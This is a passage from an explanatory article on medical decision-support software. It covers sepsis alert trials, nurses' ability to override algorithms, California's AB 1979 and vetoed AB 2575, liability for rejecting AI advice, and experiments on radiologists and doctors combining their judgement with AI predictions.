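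Results from randomised trials are more mixed. In the largest, SCREEN (2025), Arabi and colleagues switched on alerts in Saudi hospital wards in a random order, using the wards still waiting as controls. A simple rule, not AI, triggered the alerts when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Nurses and doctors had to acknowledge the alert and document their response, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

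Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% died in hospital with the alerts on and 3.1% with them off, according to Critical Care Reviews. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, the alerts were associated with a 15% lower risk of death. Some adjustment was necessary because the trial ran through the pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of controls. But the apparent benefit depends entirely on the adjustment being correct.

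SCREEN also found possible harms. Patients who triggered an alert were about twice as likely to receive intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert (14.4% compared with 6.8%). In the alert group as a whole, 4.5% of patients newly needed dialysis or similar kidney treatment, compared with 3.6% of controls, and the difference remained after adjustment. This difference is a reason to take objections like Hart's seriously, although the trial does not show that fluids caused it.

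Trials of machine-learning alerts have mostly measured how quickly patients got treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a trial in a Thai hospital in which alerts raised the share of sepsis patients receiving antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. In an American trial of 598 patients, an alert from Epic's model combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in that group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes a third trial, which found no benefit. Scott and colleagues randomised when sites could see alerts for septic shock, and about 39% of patients received the early treatment under study whether or not the alerts were visible.

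*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which emergency department alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. Overall, there is a reasonable case for sending nurses sepsis alerts, but much less evidence for stopping nurses from overriding them. In the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER, which had the most encouraging results on deaths, clinicians could reject an alert after looking at the patient.

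### What nurses told their union

Most of the evidence on how many nurses can override software comes from National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, which surveyed over 2,300 members between January and March 2024. Where hospitals used software to predict a patient's outcome, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change the score to reflect their own judgement. Where devices used images or sound to assess matters such as pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the result.

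In an earlier survey, the same union asked nurses more directly about overrides, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Of 1,042 nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Among those roughly 250 nurses, 17% could override the software, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. Beebe's account of her position fits the last group.

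These figures show that the problem extends beyond two hospitals, but they do not reliably measure how common it is. Nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and the union was not neutral. It used the 2024 results to call for an immediate pause on AI in healthcare, and its California affiliate sponsored two AI bills in 2026, according to National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*.

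A nurse who cannot edit a score may still be free to ignore it, so the 40% figure does not measure how many nurses had to obey. Nogueira and Gleason go further than the survey in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, where they write that most nurses can't override the algorithm.

Nurses can also accept alerts too readily. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan and is a vice-president of the union, told the Journal that younger nurses often trusted the algorithm over their own observations. Clinicians warned that punishing overrides would make nurses rely on the algorithm more.

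A union can challenge a system before a hospital starts using it. When UC Davis planned to try the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, Beebe used her union's contract to request a formal discussion with managers. She told Scientific American that she got few clear answers when she asked how quickly nurses would have to respond to its alerts. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

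### Rank and Duke's Sepsis Watch

At Duke University Hospital, by contrast, nurses struggled to get doctors to act on alerts. Duke's researchers trained a system called Sepsis Watch on 50,000 patient records and sent its alerts to iPads monitored by rapid response nurses. When a patient was at high risk, a nurse had to phone an emergency department doctor. The researchers invited the ethnographer Madeleine Clare Elish to study how this worked, and she spent days shadowing and interviewing staff. WIRED described her findings in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

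Many doctors were not used to taking direction from nurses, and some responded to the calls with indifference or suspicion. Doctors asked why a patient had been flagged, but the system did not show its reasons. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nurses, said she did not have a good answer. She and her colleagues began reading the patient's chart before each call so that they could defend the warning with clinical evidence. They also learned when not to call, and how to tell whether a doctor was in the mood to discuss an algorithm's warning.

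Elish called this "repair work", meaning the often unnoticed effort that makes a disruptive technology usable. It also improved the advice, because a nurse who had read the chart could add facts that might persuade the doctor. But the nurses had to do this work because of their rank. Rank also determined whether an alert was treated as advice or as an order. A doctor at Duke could question an alert and expect the nurse to justify it, but when a charge nurse at St. Rose passed one down to Hart, he had to justify his objection.

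A better explanation from the software might have helped in both hospitals, but it would not have given Hart the power to stop the fluids. Staff at Duke also made up their own explanations. One nurse wrongly believed the system searched records for keywords, and one doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Duke's team changed its training and documentation after hearing from the nurses.

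Researchers at Columbia University built CONCERN, a warning system that uses nurses' worries to predict which patients will deteriorate. It tracks how often nurses check on a patient and what they write, including notes such as "seems off". Becker's Hospital Review reports that in early results it gave warning 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. Nogueira and Gleason write that it reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays. Doctors who might dismiss one nurse's hunch over the phone see it included in a risk score.

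## California's 2026 bills on clinicians who overrule software

Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse at UC Davis, believed that the hospital could discipline her if she overrode a sepsis alert and turned out to be wrong. On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, acted on two bills about situations like hers. He signed AB 1979, which requires hospitals and clinics to let clinicians use their own judgement when software informs a patient's care. He vetoed AB 2575, which would have stopped employers from punishing a worker merely for overriding the software. It would also have limited how far the software's makers and buyers could blame a worker for not overriding it.

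The California Nurses Association sponsored both bills, the second jointly with the state's labour federation. Unions had pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills and told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that he signed seven of them. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers.

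### What AB 1979 requires

Under the signed text, which appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), health facilities must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed clinician "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever clinical decision support informs a patient's care. Facilities also may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. For example, a hospital could not have software guide an unlicensed aide through an assessment that only a nurse may carry out.

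*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), by the Governor of California, presents the law under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". The law is weaker than that heading suggests, because it protects a clinician's ability to reach a judgement but doesn't mention what an employer may do afterwards. A hospital might let a nurse reject an alert, and a manager might then discipline her for it. She could argue that the threat of discipline had taken away her ability to judge independently, and the hospital could argue that it had taken reasonable steps. SB 947, which Newsom signed the same day, stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, but in this example the manager made the decision.

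Legislators had also weakened the bill. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) shows that an earlier version required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the software's output. A July version dropped that rule but still set penalties for hospitals and clinics that broke the law. The final version has no such penalties. Medical boards can act against physicians who violate it, and licensing boards can seek a court order if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. A hospital that pressures its nurses to follow alerts is not clearly practising without a licence, so a nurse with a complaint may struggle to find an agency that can act on it.

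Epic, the maker of the sepsis model, opposed the July version outright. Kaiser Permanente and the California Hospital Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. Opponents complained that the bill did not distinguish AI that informs a clinical decision from AI that replaces the clinician. The final law roughly makes this distinction by permitting AI that informs decisions and banning much of the AI that replaces clinicians.

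### What AB 2575 would have added

Under the last version of AB 2575 published by CalMatters, an employer could not retaliate against direct-care staff solely for their "override of, or reliance on" the software's output. A worker could complain to the state Labor Commissioner, who could then order temporary relief, issue a citation or sue the employer.

| | AB 1979 (signed) | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
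| Who it covers | Licensed clinicians | Workers providing direct patient care |
| Main rule | Facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve independent judgement | Employers may not punish a worker solely for overriding or relying on software |
| Main enforcers | Medical and licensing boards | Labor Commissioner |
| Effect on lawsuits by patients | No rule on failure to override | Bars one defence based on failure to override |

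Even with this protection, workers would have had to meet the standard of care, the level of skill and care the law expects of a reasonable professional. They would also have had to follow their employer's written procedures, except any that required them to "accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding" the software.

Much would therefore have depended on how a hospital worded its procedures. A rule that nurses must obey every sepsis alert would not have counted against Beebe, but a rule that they must draw blood from any patient with a fever and a fast pulse probably would have, even if the software had spotted those signs. With good legal advice, a hospital could have rewritten many of its protocols to refer to the patient's signs instead of the alert.

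### Superseding cause

The other half of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits by injured patients. A person whose carelessness contributed to some harm can escape liability if a later, unforeseeable event, which lawyers call a superseding cause, broke the connection. If a garage repairs a car's brakes badly and the driver brakes a little late and hits a wall, the garage is still liable, because drivers often brake late. But if the brakes fail, the driver coasts safely to the kerb, and a stranger sets fire to the parked car, a court would probably treat the arson as a superseding cause and not make the garage pay for the fire, even though the car would not have been there without the garage's mistake.

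Suppose a program recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a tired nurse gives it. The program's developer might argue that any competent nurse would have caught the error, and that the nurse's failure to do so was a superseding cause. If the court agrees, the developer owes the patient nothing. Otherwise, the jury can divide the fault. If it assigns 60% to the developer and damages are $1 million, the developer's share is $600,000.

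AB 2575 would have barred the developer, and any hospital that chose or deployed the program, from using the argument that reduces their share of the blame to zero. Either could still have argued that the nurse deserved most of the blame, or shown that it had taken precautions such as warning users about the program's limits. The rule would not have applied to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians.

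The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) explains that California already bars developers and users of AI from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still try to blame the person who trusted the system. Courts might often reject that argument without a new law, since it is foreseeable that a busy nurse will accept a wrong output. The bill would have ruled the argument out, so patients would not have had to fight it in court.

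### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish, the ethnographer who studied Duke's sepsis system, describes the pattern that worried the bill's supporters. She compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who had only limited control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

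One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They stalled the aircraft, and much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Elish argues that concentrating on the last person who touched the controls draws attention away from those who designed the system and decided what that person would have to do when it failed. She does not claim that the operators in her cases did nothing wrong.

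A nurse who must carry out a protocol after every alert is in a similar position. If the treatment harms the patient, her licence may be at risk because she gave it. The Swiss court that dealt with the Überlingen collision mostly avoided this result by convicting managers, which it could do only because investigators had uncovered years of tolerated understaffing. An ordinary drug error may not prompt such a thorough investigation.

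### The unions' case, the hospitals' case and the veto

Liz Ortega, who wrote AB 2575, argued that employers were pressing health workers to defer to systems that might be opaque, wrong or biased, and that the workers risked blame when the advice failed. Her bill therefore protected workers who relied on the software as well as those who overrode it. National Nurses United argued that the bill would make it harder for developers and deployers to avoid accountability for harm.

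A coalition of hospitals, physicians' groups, insurers and technology companies opposed AB 2575. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the coalition told state senators that clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility". It warned that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review, and would expose hospitals to liability if they responded to a clinician's error with discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine the clinician's work. The association's summary, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, said the bill would bar hospitals from acting against a worker who overrode the software, "even when a patient is harmed".

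The coalition's objection is partly right. If a nurse's override was reasonable and the patient still came to harm, the hospital could not have punished her for the override alone. Many people would consider that a good rule, because sound decisions sometimes turn out badly. But the bill did not protect a nurse whose override fell below the standard of care, so "unrestrained authority" overstates what it gave her. The coalition had a stronger case about the risk to employers. A hospital that disciplined a nurse for careless work might have had to prove that carelessness was its real reason, and some managers would have chosen not to discipline her.

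The coalition's letter also criticised disclosure requirements that were no longer in the last version of the bill. Ortega had dropped several other provisions in April, including a ban on technology that would "replace or limit" professional judgement. Technology groups had pointed out that radiologists had used software to find tumours for over a decade, and that this had helped patients even though it arguably replaced part of their judgement.

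Newsom's stated reason for the veto was narrower than the coalition's case. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to settle questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. He gave no reason for rejecting the rule on superseding cause.

The bill's drafters had tried to meet this objection by specifying that the commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and that the commissioner's findings would not settle a malpractice case. This would have helped only partly. If a hospital said it had disciplined a nurse for missing obvious signs of sepsis, and she said it was for rejecting the alert, the commissioner could hardly choose between these accounts without some idea of whether the signs were obvious. The commissioner's office could have consulted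 clinical experts, though, and the objection does not affect the liability rule, which courts would have applied.

### If the software is usually right

The unions mostly cite cases in which the software made a mistake, while the hospitals mostly assume in their letter that overriding it endangers patients. Both positions are harder to defend when a system is right in 90% of cases and better on average than the staff who use it.

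In the worked example near the start, an expert who chose overrides carefully improved on the machine's results, while one who overrode it at random made them worse. But the careful expert was still wrong in 15 of 50 overrides. A hospital that disciplined staff for every wrong override would have punished that expert 15 times, even though the expert's overrides helped patients overall. If the hospital could never act on overrides, though, it would have no way to stop the expert who made them at random.

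A record of a nurse's overrides and their results could show whether she is usually right to overrule the software, which a single case cannot. Neither bill required hospitals to keep such a record. Under AB 2575, a hospital might have been able to use one as evidence that a nurse's work fell below the standard of care, or as a reason to retrain her. The bill did not define retaliation precisely enough to settle whether mandatory retraining would count.

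Even accurate software can make errors that a clinician would catch. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a hospital that trained models on 15,000 pneumonia patients to predict who was at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating patients with asthma outside the hospital. These patients had died less often than others, but only because doctors knew they were in danger and gave them extra care. If the hospital had forbidden overrides because of the model's overall accuracy, it would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

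Clinicians who are free to override software may not do so when they should. In a statement that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences reproduces, Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, argued for regulation by citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. But those clinicians made the final diagnoses themselves, so a law that preserves independent judgement would not by itself have prevented the drop in accuracy.

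### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

A clinician may also worry about a lawsuit, whatever the hospital's policy. Researchers have run experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each person in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four short stories. In every story, an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care to a physician, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and that decision harmed the patient.

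When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. A physician who rejected it departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice. When the AI recommended something unusual, participants did not show similar leniency toward a physician who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Lawyers had generally expected standard care to be the safe choice, but participants seemed to give weight to the AI's advice as well.

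For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the bleed or cancer. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

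| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Agreeing with the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist, since the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Disagreeing with the AI raised the share siding with the patient by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer, compared with using no AI.

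Participants became more lenient about the brain bleed, and to a lesser extent the cancer, when they learned how often the AI's positive findings were wrong. This suggests that clinicians who reject alerts could defend themselves by showing how often those alerts are wrong. If only one sepsis alert in five is correct, a jury should hear that before deciding that a nurse ignored a clear warning.

Both experiments used short written stories, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often doctors would lose. They are better evidence of which way people's sympathies shift, and clinicians may respond to that even if few of them face a trial.

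The earlier threshold for overrides can describe the clinician's own interests too. Let *D* be the penalty a clinician expects for wrongly overriding the machine, and *d* the penalty for wrongly following it. If clinicians thought only of their own risk, they would override only when the probability that the machine was wrong exceeded:

*D*/(*D* + *d*)

If wrongly overriding the machine is nine times as bad for the clinician as wrongly following it, the clinician has reason to override only when more than 90% sure that the machine is wrong. When both mistakes would harm the patient equally, the right threshold is 50%. A clinician who is 80% sure that the machine is wrong would therefore follow it, against the patient's interests.

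In radiology, the risk of being sued mainly discourages doctors from overruling the AI. A radiologist who dismisses a finding that proves real can face a ruinous lawsuit. Accepting a false finding usually leads only to another scan or a biopsy, and patients seldom sue over those. Radiologists are therefore legally safest acting on whatever the AI flags, even though no rule requires it, and this leads to more unnecessary tests.

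A law that protected only overrides would reduce the penalty for overriding the software (*D*) but not the penalty for relying on it (*d*), which could lead clinicians to reject good advice. AB 2575 also covered reliance, so it would have reduced both penalties from employers. It would not have changed how a jury viewed a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI, because the standard of care still applied.

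### What nurses won through contracts and strikes

Nurses have also sought protection in their contracts. In January 2026 nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at three private hospital systems in New York City: Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, said the agreements ending the strike included safeguards on AI, staffing standards and protection from violence at work.

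A union contract can avoid the difficulty Newsom saw in AB 2575. These contracts usually require just cause for discipline and let the union take a dispute to an outside arbitrator. The two sides choose the arbitrator together, so they can pick someone who knows how hospitals work. Contracts can also let nurses question a system before it arrives, as Beebe did with the BioButton sensor.

Most American nurses do not belong to a union, however, so most have no such contract. A contract between nurses and a hospital also cannot bind an injured patient or a software developer. If a patient sues over a bad recommendation that a nurse followed, the developer can still argue in a California court that the nurse's failure to override it was a superseding cause of the injury.

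## Doctors and diagnostic AI that is more accurate than they are

California's new law lets clinicians reject software's advice, but they still have to judge when to do so. A doctor who sees a diagnosis from more accurate software could match the software's accuracy by copying it, or do better by adding something the software lacks. In several experiments, however, doctors who saw the software's diagnoses were still less accurate than the software alone.

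### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The most detailed evidence comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals and the rest from a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and centre of the chest.

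The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each abnormality. The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and the AI's probabilities, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy and looked at its output for 50 example patients.

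Some radiologists read each patient's case only once. Others read the same cases with and without the AI, and one group waited at least two weeks before reading a case again. These repeat readings let the researchers measure how far the AI's answer moved each radiologist's opinion.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai to assess every case, and counted an abnormality as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with that panel, which could also be wrong. The panel had the clinical histories and the AI did not, so the comparison did not obviously favour the AI.

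The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided estimate reached 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Giving them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

Showing the radiologists the AI's probabilities did not significantly improve their accuracy on average, although their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer per patient with the AI. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

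On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. They helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had confidently ruled out an abnormality less accurate. 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

### Two errors in combining the evidence

Extra information cannot hurt someone who uses it correctly, because they can always ignore it. So the losses must come from how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors in how they did this.

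The first error, automation neglect, is giving the AI's prediction too little weight compared with one's own opinion. It resembles algorithm aversion but is milder, because the radiologist accepts some of the advice. The second, signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's prediction as new evidence when it partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen. The radiologist and the AI use the same X-ray, so their judgments will often be based on the same patch.

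The researchers describe these errors with odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and 20% gives odds of 0.25. Let *L* be the factor by which the AI's answer should multiply the odds. In their model, the radiologist's final estimate is:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(*L*)

For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and *L* includes only what the AI adds to the person's own reading. The model that best fitted the radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, with *L* calculated as if the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's.

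Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a hazy patch and estimates the probability at 50%. The AI estimates it at 2%, because it picked up details the radiologist did not use. Its estimate lowers the odds from 0.25 to about 0.02, so *L* is about 0.08, and the correct combined probability is 8%. A radiologist who gives the AI a weight of only 0.26 would estimate 34%.

Suppose the AI instead gives a probability of 40%, based entirely on the same hazy patch. That is above the 20% rate among patients, so taken alone it looks like evidence of disease, with an *L* of about 2.7. But the radiologist has already counted the patch, so the correct probability is still 50%.

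| | AI says 2%, from new evidence | AI says 40%, from the same patch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct combined probability | 8% | 50% |
| Treats the AI as independent, with full weight | 8% | 73% |
| Treats the AI as independent, with a weight of 0.26 | 34% | 56% |

The error in the first case could change the patient's treatment. Judging by their choices, the radiologists considered a needless follow-up about half as bad as a missed condition. By the override threshold given earlier, they should order a follow-up whenever the probability of the condition is above 33%. The radiologist who estimated 34% would therefore order one, even though the combined evidence puts the probability below 33%.

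In the second case, the radiologist would have done better without the AI. Urging doctors to trust the AI more would help in the first case but make the second worse by moving the estimate from 56% towards 73%. Doctors would need to know how much of the AI's answer they had already taken into account, which is hard to tell from a single number.

On average, these radiologists lowered their estimates of the chance of an abnormality when the AI was confident that there was none. A radiologist worried only about missing something would never do that. So fear of lawsuits, though a simpler explanation, doesn't seem to be enough to explain their behavior, even if the way the mock jurors treated radiologists who rejected an AI's finding gives them reason to be afraid.

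*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment, also found that people gave AI advice too little weight. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had little time to get used to CheXpert, and habits may change with longer use.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

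The fall could mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was reliable, or that they had stopped checking it carefully (automation bias). Agreement rates alone are not enough to tell which. Patient mortality did not change, even though the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

### Language models as a second opinion

Language models can advise on a whole case instead of one image. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 experiment in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from.

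| | Median score per case |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual references | 74% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The difference between the two groups of doctors was small enough to be due to chance. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the model had answered only six cases, three times each.

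The doctors may have failed to take good advice, but they may also have received worse advice than the researchers got from GPT-4, because the researchers had refined their instructions and the doctors wrote their own questions without training. The written cases also suited the model, since somebody had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and recorded the results, which is much of a doctor's work. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models can do. It is more useful as early evidence that giving doctors access to a model that diagnoses better than they do may barely improve their diagnoses.

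A much larger trial tested a language model in patient care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place at Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomised 103 of these officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read notes as clinicians typed them and gave unrequested advice, with a red alert for what it classed as serious mistakes. Clinicians could ignore the advice.

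The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment was reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. But the apparent benefit depends on that adjustment and could be due to chance.

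The tool did improve the clinicians' records. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. Agweyu and colleagues also describe an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics, in which a nearly identical tool was associated with fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. Better decisions may not have produced a measurable benefit in the trial because treatment failed for so few patients in either group.

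The researchers also asked experts to review 1,000 visits with red alerts. The experts rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%.

| What the clinician did after a red alert | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 visits. Even if these included all 195 visits in which the clinician fully followed the advice, that leaves 521 of the other 805, or about 65%. But the experts worked from records, and a clinician may have had a good reason that nobody wrote down. Red alerts also cover only cases in which the AI classified the clinician as badly wrong, so these figures are weak evidence about the clinicians' overall judgement.

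A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public that AI Consult helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would ordinarily have missed. The software prompted her to use her own senses, and she heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope that the AI could not have heard itself. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

### Letting the machine decide only where it is confident

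If doctors combine evidence badly, a hospital can avoid asking them to do so by letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and giving the rest to doctors.

Agarwal and colleagues worked out which cases should go where. For each possible AI prediction, the hospital compares three options: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. It chooses the one with the lowest value of:

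*m* × *V* + *C*

Here *m* is the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis, *V* is the expected harm from errors (measured in missed diagnoses), and *C* is the cost of the radiologist's time. The researchers set *C* at $10 per patient when a radiologist was involved and zero when the AI decided alone.

Suppose a missed diagnosis costs $1,000, a needless follow-up costs $500, and the AI's probabilities are accurate. If a patient has a 2% chance of having the condition, clearing the patient has an expected cost of $20. A radiologist is slightly more accurate in such cases, with mistakes that cost $15 on average, but the radiologist's time costs another $10, so the AI should decide. If the probability is 40%, ordering a follow-up has an expected cost of $300, because it is needless 60% of the time. If a radiologist's mistakes in these cases cost $220 on average, the total with the radiologist's time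 is $230, so the radiologist should decide.

The researchers applied this rule to cloudy areas in the lungs, using their measured accuracy figures. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. As that cost rose, radiologists would decide more cases, up to a maximum of 51%, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the hospital would show them the prediction far more often.

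*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested the same idea in an online experiment where people checked whether claims were true. Under the best policy, the AI decided the claims it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing the AI's prediction. Showing them the prediction added almost no benefit beyond that of dividing the claims. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy and less because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

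The two experiments had conflicting results on whether people should see the AI's prediction in hard cases, but in both, most of the benefit came from dividing the work. However, fact-checking by online participants is very different from medicine, and the radiology calculation covered only one condition at a time. A radiologist checking the lungs may also notice a broken rib, which an AI designed to detect only lung disease would not report.

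The rule also depends on the AI's confidence being justified. The pneumonia model described earlier was wrong about patients with asthma, and under this rule no doctor would see a confident mistake like that. A hospital would need to send doctors a random sample of the cases in which the AI is confident to find out how often such mistakes occur.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best clinical evidence for dividing cases between doctors and AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, but in MASAI an AI risk score determined whether one or two would read it, according to Lund University. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI could not clear a woman by itself.

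*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomised 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. They then counted interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. A screening method that misses more cancers should lead to more interval cancers.

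| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without more false alarms and cut the number of readings by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Using one reader instead of two halves the readings for a mammogram, so a 44% cut means that nearly nine in ten mammograms were each read by only one radiologist.

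ecancer reported that the AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but this overstates the evidence. The figure comes from 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and is compatible with anything from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 18%. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than double reading, and it did so. The higher sensitivity is unlikely to be chance.

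AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, when they could have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many belong to each group, or whether the earlier diagnoses saved lives.

MASAI also does not show how much of the improvement came from dividing the mammograms, because the radiologists saw the AI's marks as well. Its results strongly support using AI to decide which mammograms need a second radiologist, but give weaker support for removing the first. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, hospitals could save work in the same way only by letting the AI clear some women without a radiologist.

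### Loss of skill

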